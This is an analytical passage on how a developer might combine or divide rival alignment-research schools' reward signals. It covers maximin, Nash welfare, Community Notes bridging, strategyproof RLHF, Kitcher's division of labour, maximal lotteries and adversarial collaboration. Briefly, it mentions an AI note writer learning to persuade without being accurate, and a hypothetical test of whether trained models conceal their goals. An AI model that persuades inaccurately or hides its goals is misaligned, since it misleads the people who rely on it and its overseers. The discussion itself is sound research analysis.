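| Rule | Everyone gives 6 | Half give 10, half give 2 | Paper that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
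| Average score | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| Lowest score | 6 | 2 | The agreed paper |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 6 | 4 | The agreed paper |
| Highest score | 6 | 10 | The contested paper |
| Share of raters who give at least 8 | 0% | 50% | The contested paper |

Rewarding the highest score would let each school's favourite ideas through, even those with flaws that only the other school notices. Rewarding the lowest score would give each school almost a veto. A developer could avoid choosing a rule by running each school's policy separately, but would then have to decide how much computing time and expert attention each policy gets.

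## Rewarding research that rival schools both endorse

A developer who trains one policy on several schools' scores can make a high reward depend on approval from all of them. This stops a large school from outvoting a small one, but it also lets each school keep the reward low for work it dislikes.

### Averages, minimums and products

Suppose two schools' reward models score papers from 0 to 1, and 70% of the raters belong to the experimental school.

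| Paper | Experimental school | Theoretical school | Weighted mean | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A ranks above B under the weighted mean. B ranks above A under the maximin rule, which uses only a paper's lowest score, and under Nash welfare, which multiplies the scores.

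Moving from B to C raises the experimental school's score by 50% and lowers the theoretical school's by 17%. Nash welfare ranks C higher because it compares percentage changes, while maximin ranks B higher because no gain to one school can offset a loss to the school that is worse off.

The product in the table doesn't account for the sizes of the schools. A developer can include them by raising each school's score to the power of its share of the raters. Paper A then gets 0.9^0.7 × 0.2^0.3, or 0.57, which is still just below Paper B's 0.60. Paper A would win if the experimental school had more than 73% of the raters, compared with 57% under the weighted mean.

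Both rules depend on how schools use the scale. If the theorists halved all their scores, the order under Nash welfare would stay the same, but the order under maximin could change. A paper with 0.7 from the theorists and 0.5 from the other school loses to B before the change and beats it afterwards, by 0.35 to 0.30. Nash welfare depends on where each school puts zero. If the theorists added 1 to all their scores, A would beat B by 1.08 to 0.96. Zero should therefore mean the same thing to each school, such as that a paper has no value.

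A developer also has to decide whether to apply maximin to each paper's scores or to each school's average score across the policy's papers. Suppose the policy can write an experiment that the two schools score 0.9 and 0.2, a theorem that they score 0.2 and 0.9, or a compromise that both score 0.5. Applying maximin to each paper would train the policy to write only compromises. Applying it to the averages would instead favor an equal mix of experiments and theorems, which would average 0.55 from each school.

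### Maximin training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced a maximin method for training language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first use a form of expectation–maximisation to sort raters into groups and fit a reward model to each group. At each step of reinforcement learning, they then train the policy on whichever group's reward model gives it the lowest average score.

The method was tested on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating raters from two groups with different tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

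| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled reward, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled reward, first group ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The bottom row shows how badly a pooled reward can serve a minority. But the middle row is the fairer comparison, because the reward models for maximin were trained on data from groups of equal size. Maximin's advantage there is only one to four points, which could easily be due to chance with 50 test prompts.

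The groups' preferences may also have been fairly easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. It is harder for a policy to satisfy both a school that wants experiments and one that thinks experiments don't address the main problem.

*MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative, objects that this kind of training is unstable because it balances competing objectives, and that it takes a lot of compute because it requires several reward models. The instability is plausible, since the target changes whenever a different group becomes the worst off. Maximin also relies entirely on whichever reward model gives the lowest score, and that model may belong to a small school with little data.

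### How Community Notes separates quality from viewpoint

The Community Notes system on X rewards agreement without a list of groups. It places raters on a continuous scale according to how they have rated before, and publishes notes that people at different points on the scale find helpful. This approach is called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which they developed at Twitter before it became X. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

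μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is a constant, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's general quality. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it raises the prediction when their signs match and lowers it when they are opposite. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The algorithm publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, regardless of how well the note suits one side.

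To find the values, the algorithm minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, known as regularisation:

Σ (rating − prediction)² + 0.15 · (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 · (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The penalty covers every rater and note, and is five times heavier on the quality term than on the viewpoint terms. This difference matters when all the approval comes from one side. If ten experimentalists approve of a paper and no theorist has rated it, the paper might be good or might just appeal to experimentalists. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well, so the algorithm minimizes the penalty by attributing five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint and one-sixth to quality. If theorists approve too, viewpoint cannot explain the approval, because an experimental viewpoint should lower theorists' ratings of the paper. The algorithm then has to raise the quality term.

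The table shows this calculation for ten raters. For simplicity, the example fixes the experimentalists' viewpoint at +1 and the theorists' at −1, and uses 0.5 as the rating predicted by μ and leniency together. The real algorithm estimates all these values together.

| Ratings | Quality | Viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experimentalists approve | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |
| 5 experimentalists and 5 theorists approve | 0.49 | 0.00 | Yes |
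| 5 experimentalists approve, 5 theorists disapprove | 0.00 | 0.50 | No |
| 9 experimentalists and 1 theorist approve | 0.48 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 9 experimentalists approve, 1 theorist disapproves | 0.00 | 0.50 | No |

With equal penalties of 0.03, the first paper's quality would be 0.25 instead of 0.08.

The last two rows show how much power bridging can give one person. Nine in ten raters approve of the final paper, which would have been enough under Twitter's earlier rule of publishing notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. Under bridging, a single theorist's disapproval reduces its quality score to zero. On a large platform, many people from each side may rate a note, but a small pool of alignment researchers could easily have only one or two theorists to rate a given paper, and their random errors would decide its score.

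The penalty also lowers the scores of items with few ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the penalty is equally strong however many people rate a note, while the evidence for high quality grows with each rating. A theory paper that few people are qualified to judge would therefore start at a disadvantage.

The original algorithm's filters on raters could also be risky in a small field. After a first run, the algorithm removed raters who agreed with fewer than 66% of its provisional verdicts and raters whose own notes had scored badly, then ran again. These filters removed about half of all raters. They are meant to exclude people with poor judgment, but in alignment research they might also exclude honest dissenters.

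### Evidence that bridging works

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users to find out whether notes changed their minds. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Those who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree. Democrats rated the notes chosen by bridging about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the simpler rules, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

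The 41% figure is probably too high, because Twitter used the same survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates. A new survey in April 2022 found an effect of 26%, but it did not test the 84% rule again. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts. This shows that the notes had an effect, but not that bridging chose better notes than another rule would have.

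Approval from both sides does not guarantee that a note is true, but notes have been accurate in at least one area. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Raters could check those notes against published medical evidence, but they could not check claims about future AI systems this way.

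### Training AI writers on cross-viewpoint approval

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using bridging as a reward. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a note and calculate the quality term from those predictions. That term would then be used to train a language model to write notes. People would still decide which notes to publish.

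Li and colleagues warned that a model trained only to maximise this score would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. It might also learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate. They suggested rewarding originality as well, so that the model keeps trying new approaches.

AI writers have since become a large part of Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on it at SpaceXAI, report that their AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, although it used only 22% of the ratings. One of its two models had extra training on Community Notes data. They say this training used information about what people had found helpful, but they do not specify the reward, so the results are not a clean test of the 2025 proposal.

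Their system shows how a writer that depends on cross-viewpoint approval can become selective about topics. It predicts which posts are likely to receive a successful note and ignores most of the others. In the largest feed, this filter kept 17% of posts. The full feed included 73% of the posts on which people wrote successful notes, but the filtered feed included 56%. Some of the rejected posts had too few viewers to attract enough ratings, so controversy was not the only reason for rejection. Still, a research policy trained with a bridging reward could similarly learn to avoid questions on which the schools rarely agree.

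Li and Bakker tested a different AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters favoured them by almost as much. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes' advantage shrank towards both political extremes. AI can evidently write notes with broad appeal, but they may please people in the middle more than committed members of either side.

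### What bridging would reward in research

Bridging suits work that is useful whichever school is right. Both schools might value a careful replication, a tool for finding errors in proofs, or a dataset of models with known flaws. Bridging rewards this agreement directly, while a pooled reward can underweight it.

However, a policy can often win approval from both schools by claiming very little. A competent summary of open problems might get 0.6 from everyone, while an original paper gets 0.9 from one school and 0.2 from the other. Pooled training also favours compromise, through the Borda score, but bridging can favour the summary even when a large majority strongly prefers the original paper. Wojcik and colleagues recognised a similar danger, that in an extreme case their system might be good at identifying quality only on trivial topics, but they report that it produced good notes on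 contentious ones.

More seriously, a school could block results that refute it. Suppose theorists predict that a certain training method will make models conceal their goals, and a careful experiment finds no sign of this. Experimentalists might give the paper 0.9. Theorists might give it 0.2 because they think the models were too weak to show the effect, and they could be right. These are the same scores as paper A's, so maximin and Nash welfare would each give an important refutation the same reward as a paper that merely appeals to one school. Either rule would discourage the policy from writing papers that could show a school to be wrong.

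A developer can reduce this problem by asking raters to score soundness and importance separately. Both schools would have to approve the method, but enthusiasm from one would be enough to show that the question matters. If the theorists rated the experiment's method at 0.8, the paper would pass. Raters should score the method before they see the result, because they may judge it more harshly if they dislike the result, as the trial with orthopaedics reviewers suggests.

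### How schools could game the scores

A school can gain by exaggerating its scores. Under the weighted mean, A beats B by 0.69 to 0.60. If the theorists report 0 for A and 1 for B, B wins by 0.72 to 0.63. The experimentalists can respond by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B, and A then wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Once both schools report these extremes, the larger school wins and the scores no longer show how strongly either school prefers one paper to the other.

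Under maximin, the experimentalists can make A win by pretending to dislike B, the compromise. If they lower their score for B from 0.6 to 0.1, A wins because its lowest score is 0.2 and B's is now 0.1. The theorists can then lower their score for A to 0. If each school gives 0 to everything except its own favourite, nearly every paper gets a reward of 0 and the policy has little to learn from. In Chakraborty and colleagues' method, a school could also gain by scoring everything low, because each training step serves the group that appears worst off. Putting the schools' scores on a common scale would correct for a school that marks every paper down, but not for one that marks down only particular papers.

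Under bridging, a rater could instead pose as a member of the rival school. In the table of ten raters, replacing one experimentalist's approval with a theorist's raised a paper's quality from 0.08 to 0.48. An experimentalist who rated like a theorist for long enough could thus gain a lot of influence, then use it to approve a few experimental papers. Wojcik and colleagues think bridging and the filters on raters provide some protection against manipulation, but did not analyse it in detail.

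None of this shows that alignment researchers would rate dishonestly, though Berg and colleagues' survey suggests they know their colleagues' priorities well enough to rate strategically. Requiring written critiques would make exaggeration harder, because a rater who gave a good paper 0.1 would have to explain why.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that almost any voting rule can reward dishonesty. Their theorem covers rules that choose one winner without chance, accept any combination of rankings, and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, or one voter's favourite always wins. Gibbard's version also covers rules that use scores instead of rankings, so switching from the mean to maximin or Nash welfare cannot remove every incentive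 to lie.

The theorem shows only that some situation exists in which a voter would gain by lying, not how often this happens. A voter who lies after misjudging the others' ratings may end up with a worse result. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where nobody has a reason to lie under majority voting. But a reward model learns from comparisons of many papers, and a rater's answer about one pair can affect the rewards for other papers.

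Some rules also give raters no reason to lie when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose raters disagree only about how much weight to give experimental content, and each is less satisfied the further the chosen weight is from their ideal. Taking the median of the weights they report is one such rule, as it is for reviewers' overall scores, because a rater who lies can't bring the median closer to their own ideal.

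Another way around the theorem is for the developer to pick a rater at random and follow that rater's preference. Raters then always do best by answering honestly, but a compromise can win only if it is some rater's favourite. Suppose one school scores an experiment 0.9 and a theorem 0.2, the other school scores them the opposite way, and each school has the same number of raters. Each school would then get 0.55 on average, so both would prefer paper B, which gives each of them 0.6.

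### Learning from raters who may lie

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this theory to training on human ratings. A method is strategyproof if raters can never expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. They proved that neither Chakraborty and colleagues' maximin method nor a method that maximises average satisfaction is strategyproof. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the second method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

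However, with k raters, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, measured by the raters' average satisfaction. For a pool of 16, average satisfaction could be as little as one-sixteenth of what was possible. The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result. If the method always follows one rater, everyone else may want the opposite, and if it chooses between only two fixed options, both may be nearly worthless. These are worst cases, and a typical loss could be much smaller.

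Kleine Buening and colleagues also designed a method that is approximately strategyproof under stronger assumptions. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature of an answer and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data. If d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Four times as many comparisons would therefore halve it. The limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one has two parts, which grow in proportion to

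√(d/k) and k · √(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

The method would be hard to apply to alignment research. It assumes that a rater's score is a weighted sum of known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently, but a 1,000-word research plan often cannot include more theory without cutting some experimental detail. Median weights, like median scores, can also fail to reflect a minority school's views.

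Strategyproofness protects against individuals acting alone, but a school's members could coordinate their ratings. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose limiting what a whole group can gain. In the strictest version, a group with 30% of the raters could never raise its favourite option above 30% of the policy's output, whatever its members reported. A developer can achieve this by giving each group a share of the output proportional to its size. Under that rule, a paper no longer needs approval from both schools.

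## Dividing research effort between the schools' reward models

Instead of combining the schools' scores, a developer can run a separate stream of automated research for each school and divide the compute between the streams. Each stream could have its own policy, trained on one school's reward model. Alternatively, a single policy could write many drafts, and each stream could pursue the ones its school's reward model scores highest. Either way, a school with 30% of the compute gets 30% of the research, even if the other schools would have outvoted it on every paper.

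### Why a community should spread its effort

The argument for dividing effort comes from the philosophy of science. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography gives each of them a better chance than guesswork and model-building, so they all choose it. If crystallography fails and model-building would have worked, the community never finds the structure, even though each chemist chose sensibly.

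In Kitcher's simplest model, n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra effort. The same model works for units of compute. Suppose that n units give the two schools' programmes these chances of solving a problem:

Experimental: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

Theoretical: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

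The developer has four units of research effort, and the two programmes succeed or fail independently. The last column of the table instead shows a case where progress starts slowly.

| Units for experiments and theory | Chance of at least one success | Chance if progress starts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 56% | 60% |
| 3 and 1 | 60% | 53% |
| 2 and 2 | 57% | 41% |
| 0 and 4 | 28% | 30% |

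A fourth unit would raise the experimental programme's chance by less than 4 points. The same unit would give the theoretical programme a 15% chance, which helps in the 47.5% of cases where the experiments fail, so it would add about 7 points. That unit would be better used on theory as long as theory's chance with unlimited compute was above 16%.

The case for dividing compute is stronger when there is more of it. With eight units, the best split is five and three, which succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 60% if all eight go to experiments. Kitcher likewise finds that a larger workforce favours dividing the work, and cheap AI agents could make the workforce very large.

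The result also depends on how the two programmes' chances are related. Kitcher assumes, to simplify the algebra, that at most one method can succeed. Then the 3–1 and 2–2 splits both succeed 67.5% of the time. But if theory could succeed only when the experiments did too, the 3–1 split would succeed 52.5% of the time, and the developer should put everything into experiments. Rival schools are probably closer to Kitcher's assumption, because they disagree about what future systems will be like.

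The last column uses Kitcher's second model, in which a method achieves little until enough people work on it. If a programme needs all four units to reach its full chance p, a share x of them gives it a chance of p(3x² − 2x³). One unit would give theory a chance of less than 5%, so the developer should concentrate on one programme. Theory may well fit this model if researchers must work on definitions for years before they can prove anything useful.

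Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. That is reasonable when the question is the structure of a molecule, but two schools of alignment research could each produce a solution that only its own members accept.

A further model in the same paper covers a choice between two theories when only one is true. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses u₁. If the community divides its effort and the true theory overcomes its problems, the community gains a smaller amount, u₂. With enough people to give both theories a fair chance, dividing is better if

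p · u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) · u₁

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems. Suppose u₂ is 80% of u₁. A developer who is 60% confident in one school should divide the effort if p is above 25%. At 80% confidence, p would have to be above 75%.

### How to set the shares

As when choosing raters, the developer could give each school an equal share, or set shares by credence or by the size of the school. The choice matters less here because even a small school gets some research done. In the four-unit example, equal shares succeed 57% of the time, and shares of two-thirds and one-third, in proportion to the programmes' prospects, succeed 59.5% of the time. Giving theory only 8% of compute, which matches its share of the outputs Arb Research counted, succeeds 58% of the time. So if progress starts quickly, a developer doesn't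 need precise estimates.

Kitcher shows that scientists competing for a prize can reach roughly the two-thirds and one-third split without anyone planning it. Each has a better chance of winning by using a less crowded method, so some leave the more promising one. AI agents trained on one pooled reward would not have this incentive, because a paper's score does not fall when many other agents pursue the same approach.

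All these calculations use success probabilities that nobody knows, an idealisation that Kitcher acknowledges. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised his model. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project, they proposed a model in which scientists have to explore to find out which approaches will succeed.

Bandit rules apply a similar idea to budgets by trying several options and moving resources towards those that do well. One common rule, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each stream, draws one rate at random from each range, and gives the next unit of compute to the stream with the higher draw.

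Such rules can give too little effort to a school whose results take longer. Experiments can produce a result quickly; Chen and colleagues' agents trained and scored a model in about half an hour. Judging a theory may require waiting for experts to argue about it, or for models capable enough to test it. Suppose that after 12 months the experimental stream has had eight successes and four failures, while the theoretical stream has produced nothing that anyone can judge. If the developer began by treating every success rate as equally likely and doesn't count the months without a theoretical result as evidence, theory gets the next unit 36% of the time. If the developer instead counts each of those months as a failure, that falls to about 0.02%.

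The developer can limit this risk by guaranteeing each stream a minimum share, such as 20%. The developer also needs a measure of success that both schools accept. Each policy's score from its own reward model will rise during training whether or not the research improves, and if the rival school did the scoring, it could cut off the stream's funding.

### Majority rule or proportional shares

A voting rule can instead derive the shares from raters' comparisons. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability, which a developer could use as its share of compute. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Let M(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

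Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y) ≥ 0

where the sum covers all pairs of options. In other words, no other lottery beats it on average.

The maximal lottery gives all the research effort to an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, so if 60% of raters prefer experiments to theory, experiments get all of it. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule. They see following the majority as an advantage over pooled training, which can fail to choose an option that most raters rank first.

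For a divided research field, the same property means that a minority school gets none of the research effort. Asking a Nash-trained policy for ten papers instead of one would not help, since all ten would be experiments. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing more outputs from such a policy does not achieve what it calls universal alignment, but that a policy designed to give several outputs together can.

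Maximal lotteries divide the compute only if majorities run in a circle (apart from exact ties). Suppose three schools rank experiments, theory and debate as follows:

| Share of raters | Ranking | Favourite's share under a maximal lottery | Favourite's share under proportional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Experiments, theory, debate | 50% | 40% |
| 35% | Theory, debate, experiments | 20% | 35% |
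| 25% | Debate, experiments, theory | 30% | 25% |

Experiments beat theory by 65 to 35, theory beats debate by 75 to 25, and debate beats experiments by 60 to 40. When three options beat each other in a circle like this, each option's share of the effort is proportional to the margin between the other two. Debate beats experiments by the narrowest margin, so theory gets the smallest share, even though its school is the second largest.

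The last column comes from population-proportional alignment, the method that Kim and colleagues designed to match shares to group sizes. For each option i, let uᵢ be its support in its worst head-to-head contest. The number of raters who like i best cannot exceed uᵢ, since all of them would vote for it in every contest. The method gives option i a share of

uᵢ / Σ uⱼ

When experiments and theory are the only options, a 60–40 split of raters gives them 60% and 40% of the compute. The shares also match exactly in the circular example, but not always. Suppose both groups of raters rank a compromise second. The worst-contest figures are then 60% for experiments, 40% for theory and 40% for the compromise, so their shares are 43%, 29% and 29%. The compromise gets more than a quarter of the compute although no rater ranks it first.

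Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on pairwise comparisons can match group sizes in every case, because different populations can produce identical comparisons. A developer can avoid this problem by recording each rater's school or first choice and counting the raters in each group.

No rule can both guarantee every group some proportional share and always give everything to an option that beats all the others. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts their method gradually from one goal to the other. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the fully proportional setting, the worst-served group's favourite got about half its fair share, and people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time. Pooled training and Nash learning did better on that comparison (78% and 77%), but gave at least one group nothing.

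The advantage was smaller in tests with a language model, where GPT-4.1 simulated the raters. When groups preferred different styles, the worst-served group got 50% of its fair share, compared with 38% under a standard training method. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were 14% and 13%. GPT-4.1 also judged which group each answer suited, which made these measurements noisy.

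Proportional shares are fairer to raters than majority rule, but neither rule is designed to maximise the chance of solving the problem. A small school could deserve more research effort than its share of raters would give it if its approach is promising and needs few resources, and a large school could deserve less if its next experiment would add little.

### Putting the schools' scores on one scale

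When each research stream has a fixed share of effort, the schools' scores don't need a common scale, because each policy learns from only one school's scores. A common scale becomes necessary when streams compete for spare compute or when schools choose a joint project. Without one, a school that uses extreme scores will dominate the comparison.

Suppose both schools rate ten proposals. The experimental school gives one 0, four 4s, four 6s and one 10. The theoretical school thinks that a proposal either addresses the real problem or does not, so it gives five 0s and five 100s. The developer has to choose between two of these proposals:

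| Proposal | Experimental school | Theoretical school | Raw total | Total after equalising ranges | Total after equalising variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| Q | 4 | 100 | 104 | 1.4 | 0.58 |

Q has the higher raw total mainly because theorists use bigger numbers. Range normalisation rescales each school's scores to run from 0 to 1. Variance normalisation subtracts the school's average and divides by its standard deviation, which is 2.4 for the experimental school and 50 for the theoretical one. Q still wins after range normalisation, but P wins after variance normalisation.

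The two methods differ because range normalisation looks only at the highest and lowest scores. Theorists use those two scores every time, while experimentalists rarely do, so after rescaling most choices matter more to the theorists. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) criticise range normalisation for this reason in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which considers how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. In their example, a woman is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first, so a theory she barely believes would stop her from lying to a murderer to save her family.

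MacAskill and colleagues argue that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from those of a theory that scores every option the same. For a fixed set of options, ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variances. Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods, including range normalisation. A second argument, based on the expected gain to a theory from slightly more credence, also leads to equal variances. They tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is best. Their argument extends to comparisons between people, so it is reasonable to apply it to schools, but it doesn't show whether the schools deserve equal influence.

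A developer also has to decide which proposals to use when calculating the variance. If a batch contains only experiments, theorists might score them all between 0 and 2 out of 100. Normalising within that batch would magnify those small differences until they counted as much as the experimentalists' strong preferences. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to normalise across all the decisions someone might face, which lets a school treat some choices as unimportant. The developer could approximate this with a large, fixed set of past papers, but the choice of papers would still affect the weights. Adding ten papers that theorists score 0 to the original ten would lower the standard deviation of their scores from 50 to 43 and give each of their points more weight.

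Schools can also manipulate the method by misreporting their scores. If the theorists gave Q 100 and the other nine proposals 0, their standard deviation would fall to 30, and Q would beat P by 2.6 to 1.7. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can be manipulated by lying unless it lets one party dictate the result.

### Objections to separate streams

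Each stream needs its own ratings and reward model, and perhaps its own policy. Suppose setting up a stream takes half a unit of compute. With four units, one experimental stream succeeds 55% of the time and the best pair of streams 54%, so the compute used for set-up cancels the benefit of dividing. With eight units, the pair succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 60% for one stream. Sharing a policy between streams would reduce that compute, but each school's experts would still have to spend time rating papers.

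Fixed shares can also keep a weak school going. If theory's chance with unlimited compute were only 5%, giving it one of the four units would lower the overall chance of success from 56% to 54%. Kitcher accepts this kind of loss. He thinks it was probably unreasonable for Joseph Priestley to defend the phlogiston theory of burning for as long as he did, but good for chemistry that someone gave the theory every chance. Similarly, a few geologists kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out, and geologists later accepted that continents move. But people remember the stubborn minorities that turned out to be right, so cases like continental drift make persistence look more successful than it usually is.

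Giving each school an equal share of compute also rewards a school for splitting in two, as does giving each school equal seats in a rater pool. Kim and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness. Suppose 40% of raters prefer theory, and theorists present their programme as two nearly identical ones, with all raters evenly split between the two. Each version keeps a worst-contest figure of 40%, so theory's total share rises from 40% to 57%. Dividing compute in proportion to the number of people in each school would remove the incentive to split, although schools could still gain by recruiting members. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries resist exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that copies with even tiny differences can change the result.

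Some approaches may also work only together, for example if a theory has to identify the dangerous property before an experiment can test for it. If both programmes have to succeed, the chance of success in the four-unit example is zero when experiments get all four units, 8% for a 3–1 split and 10% for a 2–2 split. Equal shares are then best, but only if the streams use each other's results. A policy trained on one school's reward model might ignore the other school's papers, so the developer would need to give every stream access to all the results and reserve some compute for joint projects.

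## Tests that rival schools agree on in advance

Dividing compute lets each school pursue its own programme, but it doesn't show which school is right. Part of their disagreement is factual, so they could settle some of it by agreeing on a test before anyone knows the result.

### How adversarial collaboration works

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state beforehand what each of them expects. According to McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, what appears to be the first explicit one dates from 1988, when two teams joined forces after their separate experiments had given markedly different results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later promoted the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. It typically has five steps:

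1. The opponents agree on the exact claim in dispute.
2. Each side derives a prediction from its theory, and the predictions have to conflict.
3. They register the predictions, along with the results that would count against each side.
4. Neutral researchers run the test and analyse the data.
5. They publish the results, and each side adds its own comments.

Agreeing on the design matters because a design can favour one side. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a survey of more than 400 experiments on consciousness. The researchers who conducted it could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

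### The Cogitate study

The Cogitate Consortium ran the largest adversarial collaboration so far, which tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

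*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of both theories helped set the predictions and the criteria for passing, while neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The teams recorded brain activity with fMRI in 120 participants, with MEG, which measures timing more precisely, in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients.

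| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | The back of the brain holds the most information about what a person sees | Supported |
| IIT | Activity there lasts as long as the image does | Passed, but information about which way a face was turned soon faded |
| IIT | Areas there stay synchronised throughout | Failed: the synchrony was brief |
| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex holds information about what a person sees | Mixed: it held the type of image, but not which face or object it was |
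| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex responds when an image appears and again when it disappears | Failed: only the first response occurred |
| GNWT | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that recognise the image | Failed on the registered measure, but an exploratory one supported it |

Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain why the second response that GNWT predicted was missing. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, but ten electrodes in visual areas did. The failure of IIT's prediction is less clear, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas it concerned.

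Ferrante and colleagues did not name a winner, and neither side gave up its theory. Quanta Magazine reports that Melanie Boly, who supports IIT, said the results corroborated its overall claim and suggested that too few electrodes might explain the missing synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, the chief architect of GNWT, suspected the second response was missing because participants' minds had wandered. Either explanation could be right, but both came after the results. Kahneman had warned the project's leaders to expect this. In his experience, when adversaries get an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they invent ways to accommodate it.

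Other researchers rejected the contest itself. In September 2023, Hakwan Lau and colleagues posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), they argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and critics noted that IIT might imply that even plants are slightly conscious. The IIT side replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Lau supports a rival theory and had attended the workshop where the project began. The group never found predictions that distinguished his theory clearly enough from GNWT, so it left his theory for another collaboration.

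The study still produced a public record of which predictions failed, and a developer could train on such a record even if no theorist changed their mind. But the letter shows that a school may not accept a test it took no part in, so a developer would need every school whose agreement matters to accept the design beforehand.

### Disagreement about AI risk

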